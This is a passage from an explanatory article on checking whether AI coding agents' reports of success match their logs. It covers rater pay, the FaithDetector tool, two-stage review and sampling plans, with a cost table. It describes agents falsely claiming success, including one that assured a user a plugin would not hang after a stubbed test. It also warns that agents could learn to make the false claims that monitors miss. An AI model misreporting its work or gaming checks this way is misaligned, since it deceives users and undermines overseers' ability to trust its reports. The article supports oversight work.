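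Later researchers have designed schemes that are harder to exploit. One described in *Spot Check Equivalence* also pays careful evaluators for predicting what careless ones will say. A rater who has read both the log and the final report could easily do that. But the scheme is complicated, and raters would have to understand it and believe that other raters will make an effort.

Paying for accuracy only on audited runs is simpler. Gao and colleagues report that a similar system worked well for peer grading in a large university class over three years. Vendors can still collect two verdicts on the same run and send disagreements to an auditor, but they shouldn't pay raters for agreeing.

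### Making checks shorter

Better tools can reduce the cost of checking without changing pay. If a tool finds the relevant evidence and cuts a full check from 30 minutes to 10, a rater paid the original $6 fee loses $4 by checking instead of $24. The penalty needed to make checking pay falls to about $333. At $25 an hour, the buyer's cost per check drops from $12.50 to about $4.20.

Such tools are now fairly good, at least for coding agents. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare an agent's report with the log. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The test left out claims that the available records couldn't settle, and raters would most want help with those.

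Raters may start trusting the tool instead of the agent. If they check every alarm but never look elsewhere, they will miss the same 13% of false claims that the tool misses. A second rater with the same tool wouldn't help. If the developer trains the agent on these ratings, it could also learn to make the kinds of false claims that the tool misses.

One precaution is to ask raters for a verdict before showing them the tool's opinion, as Rosset and colleagues did with their automated judge. Seeing the judge's opinion afterwards helped annotators catch failures they had missed. But while the judge approved only 8% of the runs that people had marked as failures, it also rejected 31% of those they had marked as successes. Raters who copied it would therefore reject a lot of good work.

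This two-stage review saves no time, because the first verdict still requires a full check. It could encourage raters to guess, wait for the tool's objections and then correct themselves. To prevent that, the vendor can record both verdicts and base any bonus on the first. Where speed matters more, the tool could show only the parts of the log it considers relevant, plus a few chosen at random from the rest, without giving a verdict.

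Tests written in advance can also shorten a check, but they can mislead raters in the same way. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a software plugin passed a startup test that used a stand-in for the real program. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the next attempt. A rater who saw only the passing test would probably have approved the work.

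### Checking every run or only a sample

Many buyers won't pay for a full check on every run, but they have alternatives to a quick look at all of them. Suppose a buyer has 10,000 runs in which the agent claims success, and 3,000 of the claims are false. The table compares four ways to spend the money if full checks cost $12.50 each and catch 80% of the false claims. It leaves out audits and the cost of the tool.

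| Plan | Full checks | Cost | False claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 per run, raters accept every claim | 0 | $60,000 | 0 |
| Full check on every run | 10,000 | $125,000 | 2,400 |
| Full check on a random 10% | 1,000 | $12,500 | 240 |
| Full check on runs flagged by a tool, plus 500 others | about 3,370 | about $42,000 | about 2,110 |

For the $60,000 that the first plan wastes, the buyer could have bought full checks on 4,800 runs.

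Checking a random sample of runs costs a tenth as much as checking them all and is enough to estimate the share of false claims to within about three percentage points. It also lets the buyer work with a smaller group of raters, train them well and audit them more often. But the 9,000 unchecked runs still contain about 2,700 false claims, and if the buyer counts those runs as successes in training, it rewards the agent for every false claim. It would be safer to leave the unchecked runs out and train on fewer runs with better ratings.

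The last plan catches most of the false claims for about a third of the cost of checking every run. It assumes that FaithDetector is as accurate on whole runs as on individual claims, which Yang and colleagues didn't test. The 500 extra checks, on runs chosen at random from those the tool passed, test that assumption. At these rates, those runs would contain about 27 false claims, and raters would catch about 22. If raters caught many more than 22, the tool would be missing more than expected, and the buyer couldn't safely accept runs just because the tool hadn't flagged them.
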